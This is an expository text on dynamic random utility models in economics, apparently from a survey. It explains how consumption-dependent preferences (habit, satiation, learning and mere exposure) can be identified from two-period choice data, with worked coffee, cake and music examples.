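*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) models a different way for past behavior to change preferences. Each person has a hidden preference state X, which changes continuously over time. Observers see a related signal Y, which could be a record of purchases or something else, such as market prices. From the history of Y, they infer a probability distribution μ for the hidden state. This distribution can affect both how much people value each option right away and how X develops afterwards.

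In Pramanik's example, investors repeatedly choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They infer from overall market trading how other investors feel about risk. If others seem confident, an investor may become more willing to take risks. The resulting trades change what everyone infers next.

In the coffee example, suppose shoppers see that 70% of the town bought a last week. Under a habit version of CDRUM, people who drank b would become more attached to it. In Pramanik's model, they could move towards a because most people seem to like it. Feedback through μ also depends on what others can observe. Drinking a cup of coffee in secret could change a person's own tastes in CDRUM, but it would not change the distribution that others infer.

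Formally, μ is what the analyst infers from the data. It can affect the investors only if they see much the same record as the analyst and draw much the same conclusions from it. This is plausible for a public market but less so for a household's grocery purchases, which other households rarely see.

If a confident market made both assets more attractive by the same amount, investors would rank them as before, and the feedback would not affect their choices. Pramanik proves that when the feedback does affect choices, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the resulting data if preferences in the model evolve independently of behavior, as they do in the published model by Frick and colleagues. The theorem does not settle whether a model with consumption dependence could reproduce the same data.

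## Habit, satiation and learning as different transitions

CDRUM allows any transition function t. Economists usually explain changes in preferences by habit, satiation or learning, and each explanation restricts t differently.

The shopper in the earlier example ranks a≻b≻c and drinks b because the shop has run out of a. Drinking b then moves it to the top of the ranking with probability 0.4, as a habit might. If the shopper instead got tired of b, it might drop to the bottom with the same probability. If the shopper had never tried b before, it could move either way, depending on how it tasted.

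| Order after drinking b | Habit | Satiation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| b≻a≻c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| a≻b≻c (no change) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a≻c≻b | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After a shopper drinks b, habit makes her more likely to rank it above the other brands than if she had drunk something else, and satiation makes her less likely to. Learning can change her ranking in either direction. In the table, it raises the chance that she ranks b above a from 0 to 0.2, but lowers the chance that she ranks b above c from 1 to 0.8.

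### Habit and the stock of past consumption

In Robert Pollak's 1970 model of habit, a household needs a certain amount of each good before it gets any benefit from it, and that amount rises with what the household bought in the previous period. Only the latest period matters, as in a one-period transition function. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, give consumption a longer memory. A person's utility depends on current consumption c of the addictive good, on consumption y of everything else, and on a stock S that past consumption has built up. In discrete time, the model is

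utility in period t = u(cₜ, Sₜ, yₜ), with Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + cₜ.

Each period, a fraction δ of the stock wears off and new consumption adds to it. Becker and Murphy write this in continuous time and let people spend money to reduce the stock faster.

For a harmful good such as cigarettes, the stock does two things. It lowers utility, so a long-term smoker is worse off at any given level of smoking. It also makes an extra cigarette more valuable, which economists call reinforcement. Someone who ignored the future would respond to reinforcement alone and smoke more as the stock grew. Becker and Murphy's smokers plan ahead, so they also consider the harm that a bigger stock will do later. With quadratic utility, more smoking today leads to more smoking tomorrow only if

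(σ + 2δ) · u_cS > −u_SS.

Here u_cS is the strength of reinforcement, −u_SS measures how quickly extra stock becomes more harmful as the stock grows, and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. This property, called adjacent complementarity, holds more easily for impatient people and for goods whose effects wear off quickly, because in both cases later harm counts for less.

Becker and Murphy show that when past consumption strongly affects current consumption, some steady states become unstable, and a small disturbance can lead to heavy use or abstention. Suppose half the stock S wears off each week, and a coffee drinker has S − 2 cups a week, or none if S is below 2. With a stock of 4, the drinker has two cups, which exactly replace what wears off. If the stock is 4.2, consumption is 2.2 cups, the next stock is 4.3, and the gap from 4 grows by half each week. If the stock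 starts at 3.8, it falls further below 4 each week, and the drinker has stopped by week seven. Becker and Murphy's theory also implies that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey".

A one-period transition function has no input for the stock. Suppose 20% of the stock wears off each week. Someone who has just had a first cup of coffee has a stock of 1, while someone who has had one cup a week for ten weeks has a stock of about 4.5. They made the same choice last week and may both rank coffee first, so t(x, ≻) must give them the same distribution of preferences next week, even though the second is much more likely to keep drinking coffee. A transition function with ten weeks of memory would do better, since it would cover about 89% of a lifelong weekly drinker's stock in this example. An analyst could also add the stock to the description of the person, but would then have to know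 or estimate δ.

Preference orders also don't show whether people want the preferences they have, which matters for addiction. In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2007 theory of harmful addiction, consumption is compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen by committing in advance, and a good is addictive if consuming it leads to more compulsive consumption of it. A smoker in their theory might pay to have cigarettes taken off tomorrow's menu, whereas Becker and Murphy's smoker would not, because he already plans to smoke tomorrow. Both smokers could have the same t, with cigarettes moving up the order after each cigarette, so an analyst who only observed choices from fixed menus could not tell which of them a ban would help.

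### Satiation and the taste for variety

If the repeat-purchase bonus γ in the logit model is negative, the model describes satiation. In world two, where the brands are equally appealing and γ is about 0.75, a shopper buys the same brand for about 3.1 weeks in a row on average. The average run falls to two weeks with no bonus and about 1.5 weeks with γ = −0.75. Turansick likewise describes long runs under habit and few immediate repeats under a preference for variation. Turansick also suggests that such a preference could explain why some people seem to like randomizing, since a person who tires of the option they just chose will keep switching.

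Satiation can occur even when a shopper often buys the same brand again. If brand a is ordinarily two units more appealing than b and γ is −0.75, the shopper buys a with probability 0.78 after drinking a and 0.94 after drinking b. Drinking a therefore makes the shopper less likely to choose it next time, even though they buy it most weeks.

The same good can also produce both effects at different times. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of music listening, cites Bornstein's meta-analysis of more than 20 years of experiments on repeated exposure. Liking rises with exposure, peaks, and then falls as people get bored. A transition function with one period of memory can't reproduce this curve. The inputs to t are the same whether someone plays a favourite song for the fifth time or the fiftieth, but one more play makes the song more attractive after the fifth and less attractive after the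 fiftieth.

A fall in demand after consumption need not mean that the person enjoys the good less. Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model goods such as exotic holidays, which go on giving pleasure as memories. The stock of memories follows a law much like Becker and Murphy's: each period it becomes α times the old stock plus 1 − α times new consumption. In their example with a steady income, the best level of consumption is

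cₜ = c̄ + κ(c̄ − mₜ₋₁),

where c̄ is the level that income and savings can sustain, m is the stock of memories, and κ is at least zero. If c̄ is 10 and κ is 0.5, someone with a memory stock of 12 consumes 9, and someone with a stock of 8 consumes 11. Memories partly replace new consumption here, whereas in a habit model the stock makes new consumption more attractive. Yet the direct enjoyment of a holiday never changes.

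Minardi and Savochkin also retell an old example about a mother who can give a treat to one of her two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it unless her son got one yesterday, in which case she prefers to give it to her daughter. She alternates out of fairness, but in choice data she would look like someone with a taste for variety.

### Learning by trying

Learning changes how people rank goods by changing what they know about them. In Turansick's description, a consumer chooses based on beliefs about how enjoyable each good will be, then updates those beliefs with what they learn from consuming one. Erdem and Keane (1996) modeled choices among detergent brands this way, and Crawford and Shum (2005) did the same for ulcer drugs, which suit some patients better than others.

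Learning is a form of consumption dependence only when what people learn depends on what they consume. A shopper who reads a review of brand b learns about it whichever brand they drink, so t does not depend on the choice. In the published model by Frick and colleagues, people learn about their fixed but unknown tastes in this way. If only people who drink b find out what it is like, t has to depend on the choice. Cooke (2017) argues that a model of people who are uncertain about their own tastes needs this second kind of learning, which earlier models ruled out by letting information arrive regardless of what people chose.

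Both kinds share a property that habit lacks. A person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect to value a good more tomorrow than today, because that expectation would already have raised today's valuation. If vₜ is the expected enjoyment of the good given what the person knows in period t, then

E[vₜ₊₁ | what the person knows in period t] = vₜ.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. An experience can raise or lower the valuation, but the expected change beforehand is zero.

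Suppose a good is worth +1 to half the people and −1 to the other half, and nobody knows which half they belong to. The alternative is worth 0.2 to everyone. The good's expected value is 0, so people who only care about the current period choose the alternative. Everyone then has to try the good once, which reveals its value to them. In a second population, everyone knows that the good is worth 0 to them, but trying it creates a habit that adds 0.5.

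| | Valuation before | Valuation after | Mean after | Share choosing the good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0 | +1 for half, −1 for half | 0 | 50% |
| Habit | 0 | 0.5 for everyone | 0.5 | 100% |

Learning raised the share from zero to a half without changing the mean valuation. The people who were disappointed would not have chosen the good before the trial either, so their disappointment did not reduce sales. If the alternative were worth −0.2, everyone would choose the good before the trial and only half would choose it afterwards. This second case is closer to what happens when people choose to try something new, because they usually expect it to be better than the alternative. Some then learn that it isn't and stop choosing it, which an analyst might well mistake for satiation.

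A single trial may also teach people something without changing their choices. Suppose that a good worth +1 tastes good with probability 0.58, and one worth −1 tastes good with probability 0.42. After one good experience, the valuation is 0.16, still below the 0.2 at which the preference order changes. After two, it is 0.31. The first trial leaves the order as it was, but a second good one will now change it. A one-period transition function can't represent this, because the preference order doesn't show how close the person is to changing their mind.

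Trying a good can be worth paying for if the information will help with later choices. *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* reports evidence of this from four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat. It attributes people's high bids for new foods mainly to a wish to learn how much they like them, not to the novelty of taking part in an experiment. A high first bid may therefore overstate how much the person expects to enjoy the food.

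### When choice frequencies can separate habit from learning

In the worked example, choice frequencies alone rule out learning in the habit population. If everyone chose the good after the trial, everyone would value it at 0.2 or more, so the mean valuation could not still be 0, as learning requires. With valuations between −1 and 1, learning could lead at most five sixths of people to choose the good. This would happen if the trial left five sixths of them valuing it at 0.2 and the rest at −1.

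This argument holds only if beliefs are right on average. The martingale property describes each person's own expectations, and a whole population can be wrong in the same direction. If most people have heard little jazz and wrongly think they dislike it, an hour of jazz could raise the mean valuation without creating any habit.

Choice frequencies cannot distinguish habit from learning if the habit forms in only half the people. Half then choose the good after the trial, as under learning. In both cases, t gives probability ½ to the order with the good on top and ½ to the order with the alternative on top. The CDRUM formula depends only on ν and t, so with these two options all the choice frequencies are the same under both explanations, and a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

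More alternatives with known values might. These could be amounts of money, as long as trying the good doesn't change how much people value money.

| Value of the alternative | Share choosing the good after learning | Share choosing it after a habit in half the people |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% |

The shares at different values show the distribution of valuations, and so whether their mean has risen. Here the mean is still 0 after learning but 0.25 after the partial habit. Even the full distribution would not identify every cause. If trying the good created a habit worth +1 in half the people and a distaste worth −1 in the rest, the valuations would be the same as after learning. A trial among people who already knew the good well would then be more informative, since they would have little left to learn.

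Frick and colleagues found a restriction on choices in their model where information arrives regardless of consumption. If someone picks one option from a menu that also contains another, and next period has to choose between just those two, there must be some chance that they pick the same one again. Otherwise they would have known in advance that the other option would look better, and would already have preferred it. Satiation can break this rule, for instance if everyone who chooses fish over chicken today chooses the chicken tomorrow.

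The rule applies only to menus of two brands. Suppose brand b is worth 0.2 for certain, and one of a and c is worth +1 and the other −1, but the shopper doesn't know which. The shopper first buys b. After a friend reveals which of a and c is good, the shopper never buys b again when all three are available, though nothing has made b less enjoyable. If the shop stocks only a and b, the shopper still buys b half the time.

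### Fifty rounds of music

Ratings give an analyst more direct evidence about valuations than choices do. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people choose a style of music 50 times, listen to a one-minute sample after each choice, and rate it out of ten. Of these participants, 68 chose between familiar styles (pop/rock, classical, rap/RnB and jazz/blues) and 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. Participants had a reason to rate carefully, because the experimenters drew five random sets of ten tracks from each person's session and gave that person a recording of the set they had rated highest.

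The experimenters fitted a model that combines learning with satiation. Each person has a stable average taste for every style but has to discover it by listening, and enjoyment on a given listen is

taste for the track + α/(1 + n),

where n is the number of times the person has heard the style, including this time. A positive α means satiation. For familiar music as a whole, the estimate of α was 1.84, so a style's first sample got a boost of 0.92 points and its tenth only 0.17. For unfamiliar music it was 0.82. Among the individual styles, the experimenters found clear satiation only for pop/rock, rap/RnB, African and European music.

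Average ratings also fell from rounds 13 to 25 to the second half of the session, from 5.82 to 5.47 for familiar music and from 4.96 to 4.72 for unfamiliar music. People were exploring less by then, so they should have been hearing more of what they liked. Satiation would explain the fall, but so might tiredness after dozens of samples. The model may also understate satiation, because people listen most to the styles they like best. This makes ratings after many listens higher than they would be if the experimenters had assigned the music at random.

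People also learned, more slowly as they gained experience. About halfway through the first 12 rounds, one more sample had a weight of 8% in a person's updated valuation of pop/rock and 14% for African or Asian music. These weights fell towards zero as people heard more. A model that applies the same t in every period would not capture this slowdown unless it also included how much each person already knew.

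Participants enjoyed classical music and jazz more than they seemed to expect, and pop/rock less. Taken at face value, this means that their beliefs were not right on average, so a rise in mean valuation doesn't rule out learning. However, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues inferred how much people expected to enjoy each style from how often they said they listened to it, rather than asking them directly, and someone may rarely play classical music for reasons other than expecting to dislike it.

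Participants chose a style other than the one the model predicted they would enjoy most in 61.5% of choices between unfamiliar styles and 44.7% of choices between familiar ones. Picking at random would give 75%. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues interpret this randomness as exploration by people who don't yet know their own tastes. With familiar music, people who explored more in the first 12 rounds gave higher ratings over the session than those who explored less (5.68 against 5.43). With unfamiliar music, both groups averaged 4.87, even though there was more to find out.

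## What two-period choice data must look like

CDRUM can represent habit, satiation, learning or any mixture of them, because its transition function t can take any form. But Turansick proves that it fits a random joint choice rule exactly when the rule satisfies complete monotonicity and marginality. Complete monotonicity extends the Block–Marschak inequalities of static random utility to two periods. Marginality means that first-period choices do not depend on the second-period menu. An analyst can check both conditions from observed frequencies, without knowing ν or t.

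The list of conditions is finite but soon gets long. Three brands give 144 inequalities and 72 equations, compared with 12 inequalities for a single period. Turansick describes the result as the first characterisation of dynamic random utility by a finite set of linear inequalities.

### The Möbius inverse over two periods

The two-period Möbius inverse subtracts in the same way as the one-period sums q(x, A), but over pairs of menus. It starts with q(x, y, X, X) = p(x, y, X, X), where both menus contain every option, and works down:

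q(x, y, A, B) = p(x, y, A, B) − the sum of q(x, y, A′, B′) over all other pairs of menus with A ⊆ A′ and B ⊆ B′.

In terms of choice frequencies, this is a signed sum of p(x, y, A′, B′) over the same pairs and (A, B). A term's sign is plus if A′ and B′ together add an even number of options to A and B, and minus if they add an odd number.

The three-brand example shows what these sums measure. Half the shoppers rank a≻b≻c, 30% rank b≻c≻a and 20% rank c≻a≻b, and drinking a brand moves it to the top of the ranking with probability 0.4. For people who buy b in both weeks, the sums are:

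| Week-one menu | Week-two menu | Share buying b twice | Two-period sum | People whose weight it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.3 | 0.3 | b first in both weeks |
| {b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | a≻b≻c, then b first |
| {a, b, c} | {b, c} | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | b first, then a≻b≻c |
| {b, c} | {b, c} | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.3 | a≻b≻c in both weeks |

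These sums are enough to recover the habit. The second and fourth rows cover the half of the population who rank a≻b≻c and drink b because a is missing. Afterwards, this group consists of 0.2 of the population who rank b first and 0.3 who still rank a≻b≻c. So b has moved to the top for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the group, which is the probability the example assumed.

Turansick's identification theorem covers the general case. An initial distribution ν and a transition function t generate the data if and only if, for all options and menus,

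q(x, y, A, B) = Σ ν(≻) · t≻′(x, ≻).

Here ≻ runs over the orders that place everything outside A above x and x above the rest of A, and ≻′ runs over the orders that do the same with y and B. The right-hand side is a share of people, so it cannot be negative. Complete monotonicity requires that q(x, y, A, B) ≥ 0 for every x in A and every y in B.

### Increasing differences

Complete monotonicity implies regularity for pairs of choices, which means that adding options to either menu never raises the share of people who choose x and then y. It also restricts how the two menus interact, a restriction with no counterpart in the static model.

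In the table, if *a* was missing in week one, removing it from the week-two menu too raises the share who buy *b* twice from 50% to 80%. If *a* was available in week one, removing it in week two leaves the share at 30%, because the people who drank *b* in week one already preferred it to *a*. When *a* was missing in week one, many of the people who drank *b* preferred *a*, and most of them still do in week two.

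Turansick calls the general property increasing differences. Suppose A ⊆ A′ and B ⊆ B′, and let G(A) be the rise in the share choosing x and then y when the second menu shrinks from B′ to B and the first menu is A:

G(A) = p(x, y, A, B) − p(x, y, A, B′).

The property is that G(A) ≥ G(A′).

Removing rivals of y from the second menu raises the share of people who choose x and then y by at least as much when the first menu is small as when it is large. Each side of the inequality is the share who choose x and would then choose y from B but not from B′. Anyone who chooses x from the large menu A′ would also choose it from the smaller menu A. Their preference order and consumption are the same with either menu, so t gives them the same distribution of later preferences. They therefore contribute equally to both sides. The left-hand side can also include people who choose x only because A lacks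 something they like better.

### What marginality allows

Marginality is an equation. For every option x in a menu A, and for any two second-period menus B and C,

Σ p(x, y, A, B) over y in B = Σ p(x, y, A, C) over y in C.

In the example, 80% of shoppers buy b from {b, c} in week one, whatever the shop will stock in week two. CDRUM satisfies marginality because ν does not depend on the later menu, but people who plan ahead can violate marginality.

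The condition applies in one direction only, so second-period choices can depend on the first-period menu. In the example, running out of a for a week lowers its share the next week from 50% to 30%. In models without consumption dependence, the condition applies in both directions. *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (2022), which studies choices under changing budgets, assumes that budgets don't affect how utilities evolve. Its "stability" condition therefore requires each period's choice frequencies to be independent of the other period's budget, and the fall from 50% to 30% would violate that requirement.

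Marginality does not limit how closely the two choices can be related. For example, in both the earlier population with strong habits and one whose members always want what they did not have last time, half the people start out preferring x and half prefer y, and everyone can choose either in period one.

| Menu in period two | Strong habit | Strong taste for variety |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | half x then x, half y then y | half x then y, half y then x |
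| {x} | half x then x, half y then x | half x then x, half y then x |
| {y} | half x then y, half y then y | half x then y, half y then y |

In every row, half of each population chooses x in period one, so marginality holds. When both options are available in period two, choices in the two periods are perfectly positively correlated under habit and perfectly negatively correlated under the taste for variety.

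Complete monotonicity does not imply marginality. Suppose shoppers choose between a and b by tossing a coin, except that 60% buy a in week one when both brands are available that week and only a will be available in week two. All 16 two-period sums are still positive (the smallest is 0.15), but the week-one share of a now depends on the week-two menu.

### Why the two conditions are enough

CDRUM data must meet both conditions, which is fairly easy to show. It is harder to show that any data meeting them come from some ν and t. Turansick does this by extending Fiorini's flow diagram, in which each node is a set of options and the arrow from A to A \ {x} carries the amount q(x, A). Because of marginality, the first-period frequencies form an ordinary one-period data set with a diagram of its own.

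Each arrow in that diagram stands for a group of people, and Turansick draws another diagram to show what that group does next. In the diagram for x and A, the arrow that removes y from B has the value q(x, y, A, B). With three brands, the first diagram has 12 arrows, so there are 12 further diagrams.

In each further diagram, marginality makes the flow into every intermediate node equal the flow out, and makes the total flow equal the amount on the arrow that the diagram belongs to. Complete monotonicity ensures that no amount is negative. An algorithm can then split the flow into routes from top to bottom. It picks a route on which every arrow carries a positive amount, assigns the smallest of these amounts to the corresponding preference order, subtracts it from each arrow on the route, and repeats. Each round empties at least one arrow, so the algorithm finishes after finitely many rounds.

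Turansick divides each route's amount by the total flow to get a distribution over tomorrow's orders, and uses it as t(x, ≻) for everyone in the group. In the example, the arrow for b at {b, c} carries 0.5. Its further diagram splits this into 0.2 on the route for b≻a≻c and 0.3 on the route for a≻b≻c, so t gives these orders probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If an arrow carries zero flow, nobody is in its group, so any distribution works.

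The 2023 version of the paper has a shorter proof. Turansick divides each group's sums by the group's total weight, which turns the group's later choices into an ordinary one-period data set, and then applies Falmagne's theorem to each group. That version also shows that the analyst doesn't have to test first-period choices for random utility separately. Given marginality, adding up q(x, y, A, X) over all y gives q(x, A), so if the two-period sums are nonnegative, the one-period sums are too.

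Both proofs require choosing t separately for each group. If t may depend only on preferences, someone who ranks a≻b≻c must have the same distribution of preferences tomorrow whether they drank a, b or c, so the further diagrams must agree. This makes the narrower model harder to characterise, and in 2025 Turansick described finding a finite set of linear inequalities for it as an open question. The model in which t depends only on consumption needs just one extra condition, choice set independence.

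### What the data cannot reveal about ν and t

The identification theorem also shows that even unlimited data on every pair of menus cannot fully identify the model. The sums give only the weight on each group of preference orders, and different transition functions can agree on the weight of every group.

Some people rank b≻a≻c and others rank b≻c≻a. Both groups drink b whenever the shop has it. Their choices differ only when the shop stocks a and c but not b, and then neither group drinks b. The analyst can therefore see the average effect of drinking b on the two groups together, but not its effect on each. If each group makes up half the population, and half of all the people who drink b later rank a first, the people who switched might be everyone who had a in second place, everyone who had it last, or some of each.

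The same is true of any two orders that choose x from exactly the same menus. By contrast, a≻b≻c is the only order of three brands that chooses b from {b, c} but not from {a, b}, which is why the analyst could recover its transition after drinking b. With four or more brands, a group of orders that choose x from the same menus usually has several members. If nobody has any of the orders in a group, the analyst can learn nothing about t for that group from the data.

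A second period also does not help to identify ν unless the analyst restricts the transition function t. Linked purchases separate Fishburn's two populations if nobody's taste changes between periods. But if tastes can change, drinking a could reverse the ranking of c and d for the people in the second population who buy a and would otherwise later buy d. They would then buy c, as the people who buy a in the first population do. By choosing t suitably for every option, an analyst can make either population's ν fit the other's two-period data exactly. The same holds for any two initial distributions that agree on all first-period frequencies, because they put the same weight on every group.

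### Resisting cake once but not twice

Turansick uses a case of waning self-control to show what complete monotonicity excludes. People choose between cake and a healthier option, such as salad. They can resist cake the first time they face it, but resisting wears them out, and they give in if they face it again next period.

| Menu in period one | Menu in period two | Share choosing salad twice |
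|---|---|---|
| salad | salad | 1 |
| salad | salad and cake | 1 |
| salad and cake | salad | 1 |
| salad and cake | salad and cake | 0 |

The two-period sum for salad twice, with only salad on both menus, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Increasing differences also fails, because removing cake from the second menu raises the share choosing salad twice from 0 to 1 if cake was on the first menu, but does not raise it if cake was absent. The behaviour even violates regularity, because adding cake to the first menu raises the share choosing salad and then cake from 0 to 1.

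Marginality holds because everyone chooses salad in period one, whatever menu comes later. The second-period choices after each first-period menu also look ordinary on their own. After a menu with only salad, people act as if they prefer salad, and after a menu with both, they act as if they prefer cake. We can see that CDRUM cannot fit these choices only by comparing them across the two first-period menus.

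The model fails here because resisting cake is not an input to t. Everyone takes salad when cake is available, so everyone must start out ranking salad first. They also eat salad whichever menu they face, so t must give them the same preferences in period two in both cases. But in the example, they behave differently. The model would also fail if the effect were weaker. If only 30% of the people who had resisted cake chose it the next time, the sum would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.3.

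### Options people see but do not take

Waning self-control is a special case of what this literature calls the mere-exposure effect, in which an available but unchosen option affects later choices. Turansick takes the term from psychology, citing Zajonc and Bornstein and D'Agostino. Many experiments on exposure do not test this kind of effect. Hearing a song, for instance, is both exposure and consumption, so CDRUM allows it to change how much people like the song. The model excludes any effect of seeing a record in a shop and not buying it.

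Frick and colleagues exclude the same effect in their model, which also gives past consumption no influence. In their example, two shops sell milk to similar customers. Both usually stock a non-organic brand x and an organic brand y, but in one week the second shop also stocks another organic brand, z. That week, x has 80% of sales in each shop. A week later, both shops stock only x and y. Frick and colleagues' axiom, contraction history independence, requires the people who bought x in the first week to choose x and y in the same proportions at each shop.

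Because x lost no buyers to z, nobody ranks z first, x second and y last. The people who bought x in the two shops therefore have the same distribution of preferences. If they behave differently in the second week, either seeing z caused the difference or the two shops' customers were not as similar as assumed.

Turansick's conditions imply the same thing when x changes preferences, as long as the analyst compares people who consumed the same brand. By regularity, adding z in the first week cannot raise the share who buy x in both weeks or the share who buy x and then y. Under marginality, these two shares add up to the share who buy x in the first week, which is 80% in both shops. Since neither share can rise and their total does not change, both must stay the same.

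The argument still gives a useful bound if z takes a few customers from x. Suppose x has 80% of first-week sales in the shop without z and 78% in the shop with it. The share of all customers who buy x and then y can be at most two percentage points lower in the shop with z, and it cannot be higher. Frick and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, nearly equal first-period shares must lead to nearly equal choices afterwards.

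### Should a model exclude mere exposure?

Frick and colleagues compare ruling out exposure to regularity in the static model. Regularity rules out the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that nobody chooses makes another option more popular. They regard exposure as the dynamic counterpart of the attraction effect and call both "irrational". On this view, a model that rules out exposure is useful because data could prove it wrong.

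An exposure effect can be rational, though. A shopper who sees expensive organic milk for the first time may learn that it exists, or decide that ordinary milk is a bargain, and either could reasonably change what they buy next week. CDRUM can represent what people learn from drinking the milk, but not what they learn from just seeing it in the store.

The analyst could allow exposure by making the first-period menu an input to t. The model could then fit the cake data, with t putting cake first after people have resisted it. But it would lose nearly all its restrictions across periods. The data would still have to satisfy marginality, and static random utility would still have to fit first-period choices and the second-period choices that follow each first-period menu and choice. The model would no longer link second-period choices that follow different first-period menus.

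That connection allowed the analyst to recover the 40% habit in the coffee example. When the shop ran out of a, some shoppers drank b instead, but they also did not see a on the shelf that week. Under CDRUM, the later fall in a's share is due entirely to drinking b. If shoppers had forgotten about a, the same fall would look like a habit. The shop could test for this by leaving an empty packet of a on the shelf with a "sold out" label in some weeks and removing all trace of it in others.

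A more serious difficulty is that a strong exposure effect can pass both of Turansick's tests. Suppose half the people prefer salad and half prefer cake, and their preferences normally stay the same. As before, the salad lovers turn down cake once but take it the next time. The cake lovers take cake whenever they can.

| Menu in period one | Choices from salad and cake in period two |
|---|---|
| salad and cake | half salad then cake, half cake then cake |
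| salad | half salad then salad, half salad then cake |
| cake | half cake then cake, half cake then salad |

Every two-period sum is now zero or more, and marginality holds, so CDRUM fits perfectly. Oddly, in the fitted model eating salad reverses everyone's preferences, so that salad lovers come to prefer cake and cake lovers who have to eat salad come to prefer it. In fact, eating salad changed nobody's preferences. When only salad was available in period one, the people who chose it again had liked it all along, but the choice frequencies do not show that.

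The effect can go undetected because the analyst cannot tell how many of the people who ate salad with no alternative would have taken cake. The more of them who would have, the more freely the analyst can choose t to fit the data. If 80% of people preferred salad at first, the data would violate complete monotonicity only if more than a quarter of them gave in after resisting cake. If everyone preferred salad at first, as in Turansick's version, any exposure effect would be detectable.

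An experimenter looking for mere exposure should therefore add an option to the first menu that hardly anyone will choose, like brand z in the milk example. A popular option would change who consumes what, and CDRUM could then explain much of the exposure effect as an effect of consumption.

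## Telling an effect of consumption from tastes that persist

CDRUM can fit choices whether consumption changes preferences or preferences persist, so an analyst whose data satisfy complete monotonicity and marginality can't yet tell which is happening. Changing the first-period menu can help tell them apart. If a shop stocks only brand a for a week, it changes what its customers drink that week, but not the tastes they already had.

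### Stocking only one brand

Worlds one, two and three from earlier produce the same two-week shares when both brands are always available, although drinking a brand affects later choices only in world two.

Now suppose the shop stocks only a in week one, everyone drinks it, and b is back on the shelf in week two. In world two, 68% of shoppers choose a again, as after the free packet of a. In world one, the share is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. In world three, where 68% of shoppers keep their favourite from week to week, the share is also ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.5.

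| Share choosing a in week two | World one (fixed tastes) | World two (habit) | World three (drifting tastes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose a over b in week one | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| People who could only get a | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| People who could only get b | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

In worlds one and three, choosing a over b is evidence of a taste for a. When a is the only brand, people who prefer b drink a too, so having drunk a is not evidence of a shopper's taste.

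The predictions are 18 percentage points apart, which is large enough to see in a small sample. With 100 shoppers, the standard error of a share near one half is about 5 points. One week with a single brand on the shelf can therefore separate worlds two and three, which would be impossible using only weeks with both brands, however many were observed.

The same experiment also measures the size of the effect correctly when tastes persist. In the earlier logit example, an analyst who ignored the lasting noise would have estimated the bonus for repeating a choice at 1.36, when the true value is 0.75. If everyone has to drink a in week one, the lasting noise favours a for some shoppers and b for others, and a's share in week two is 0.68. The analyst then gets the correct value, ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75.

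### When only the choice matters

If t depends only on the choice, what else was on the shelf makes no difference to what people who drank b choose next. Turansick calls the resulting condition choice set independence. Take any option y in a second-period menu B. The ratio

p(x, y, A, B) / p(x, A)

must be the same for every first-period menu A from which some people choose x. It is the share who go on to choose y from B among the people who chose x. World two satisfies the condition, because 68% of the people who drank a choose it again whether or not b was available. Worlds one and three violate it, because the share is 68% if b was available and 50% if it wasn't.

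The three-brand example, in which drinking a brand moves it to the top of the ranking with probability 0.4, also violates this condition. When the shop stocks only b and c in week one, 80% of shoppers drink b, and 62.5% of those (50% of all shoppers) then choose it again from the full range. When the shop stocks all three brands in week one, only people whose favourite is b drink it, and all of them choose it again.

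Turansick proves that a purely choice-driven transition function fits the data if and only if the data satisfy complete monotonicity, marginality and choice set independence. Choice set independence is the only extra condition needed because the analyst can start from what people choose after a menu that contained only x. The Möbius sums of these later choices are totals of two-period sums, which are never negative under complete monotonicity, so some distribution over preference orders fits the choices. The analyst uses this distribution as t(x). By choice set independence, people who took x from a larger menu later choose in the same way, so the same t(x) fits their choices too.

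The condition allows the first choice to affect the second through habits of any strength. Turansick suggests that a firm might want to know whether habit alone drives its customers' choices, because it could then set its prices to attract first-time buyers.

### When only the preference matters

If t depends only on the preference, what people drink in the first period doesn't affect what they want in the second. Total second-period shares therefore can't depend on the first-period menu. For any y in B and any two first-period menus A and A′,

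Σ p(x, y, A, B) over x in A = Σ p(x, y, A′, B) over x in A′.

This condition is marginality with the two periods swapped, and a simple name for it is menu independence. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) uses "marginality" for the requirement in both directions.

In an example from Turansick, lasting preferences satisfy menu independence but violate choice set independence. Half the people rank x≻y≻z in both periods and the other half rank z≻y≻x. In the second period, everyone chooses between x and y.

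| Menu in period one | Lasting order | Choice in period one | Choice from {x, y} in period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x≻y≻z | x | x |
| {x, y} | z≻y≻x | y | y |
| {y, z} | x≻y≻z | y | x |
| {y, z} | z≻y≻x | z | y |

Half the people choose x in period two after either menu, as menu independence requires. But people who take y from {x, y} prefer it to x and choose it over x again later, while people who take y from {y, z} do so only because x is missing, and later choose x over y. A purely choice-driven model has only one distribution, t(y), for everyone who took y. It would have to rank y above x with probability one to fit the first menu and with probability zero to fit the second.

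Strong habits do the opposite. In the earlier habit population, second-period shares depend on the first-period menu, so no purely preference-driven model fits.

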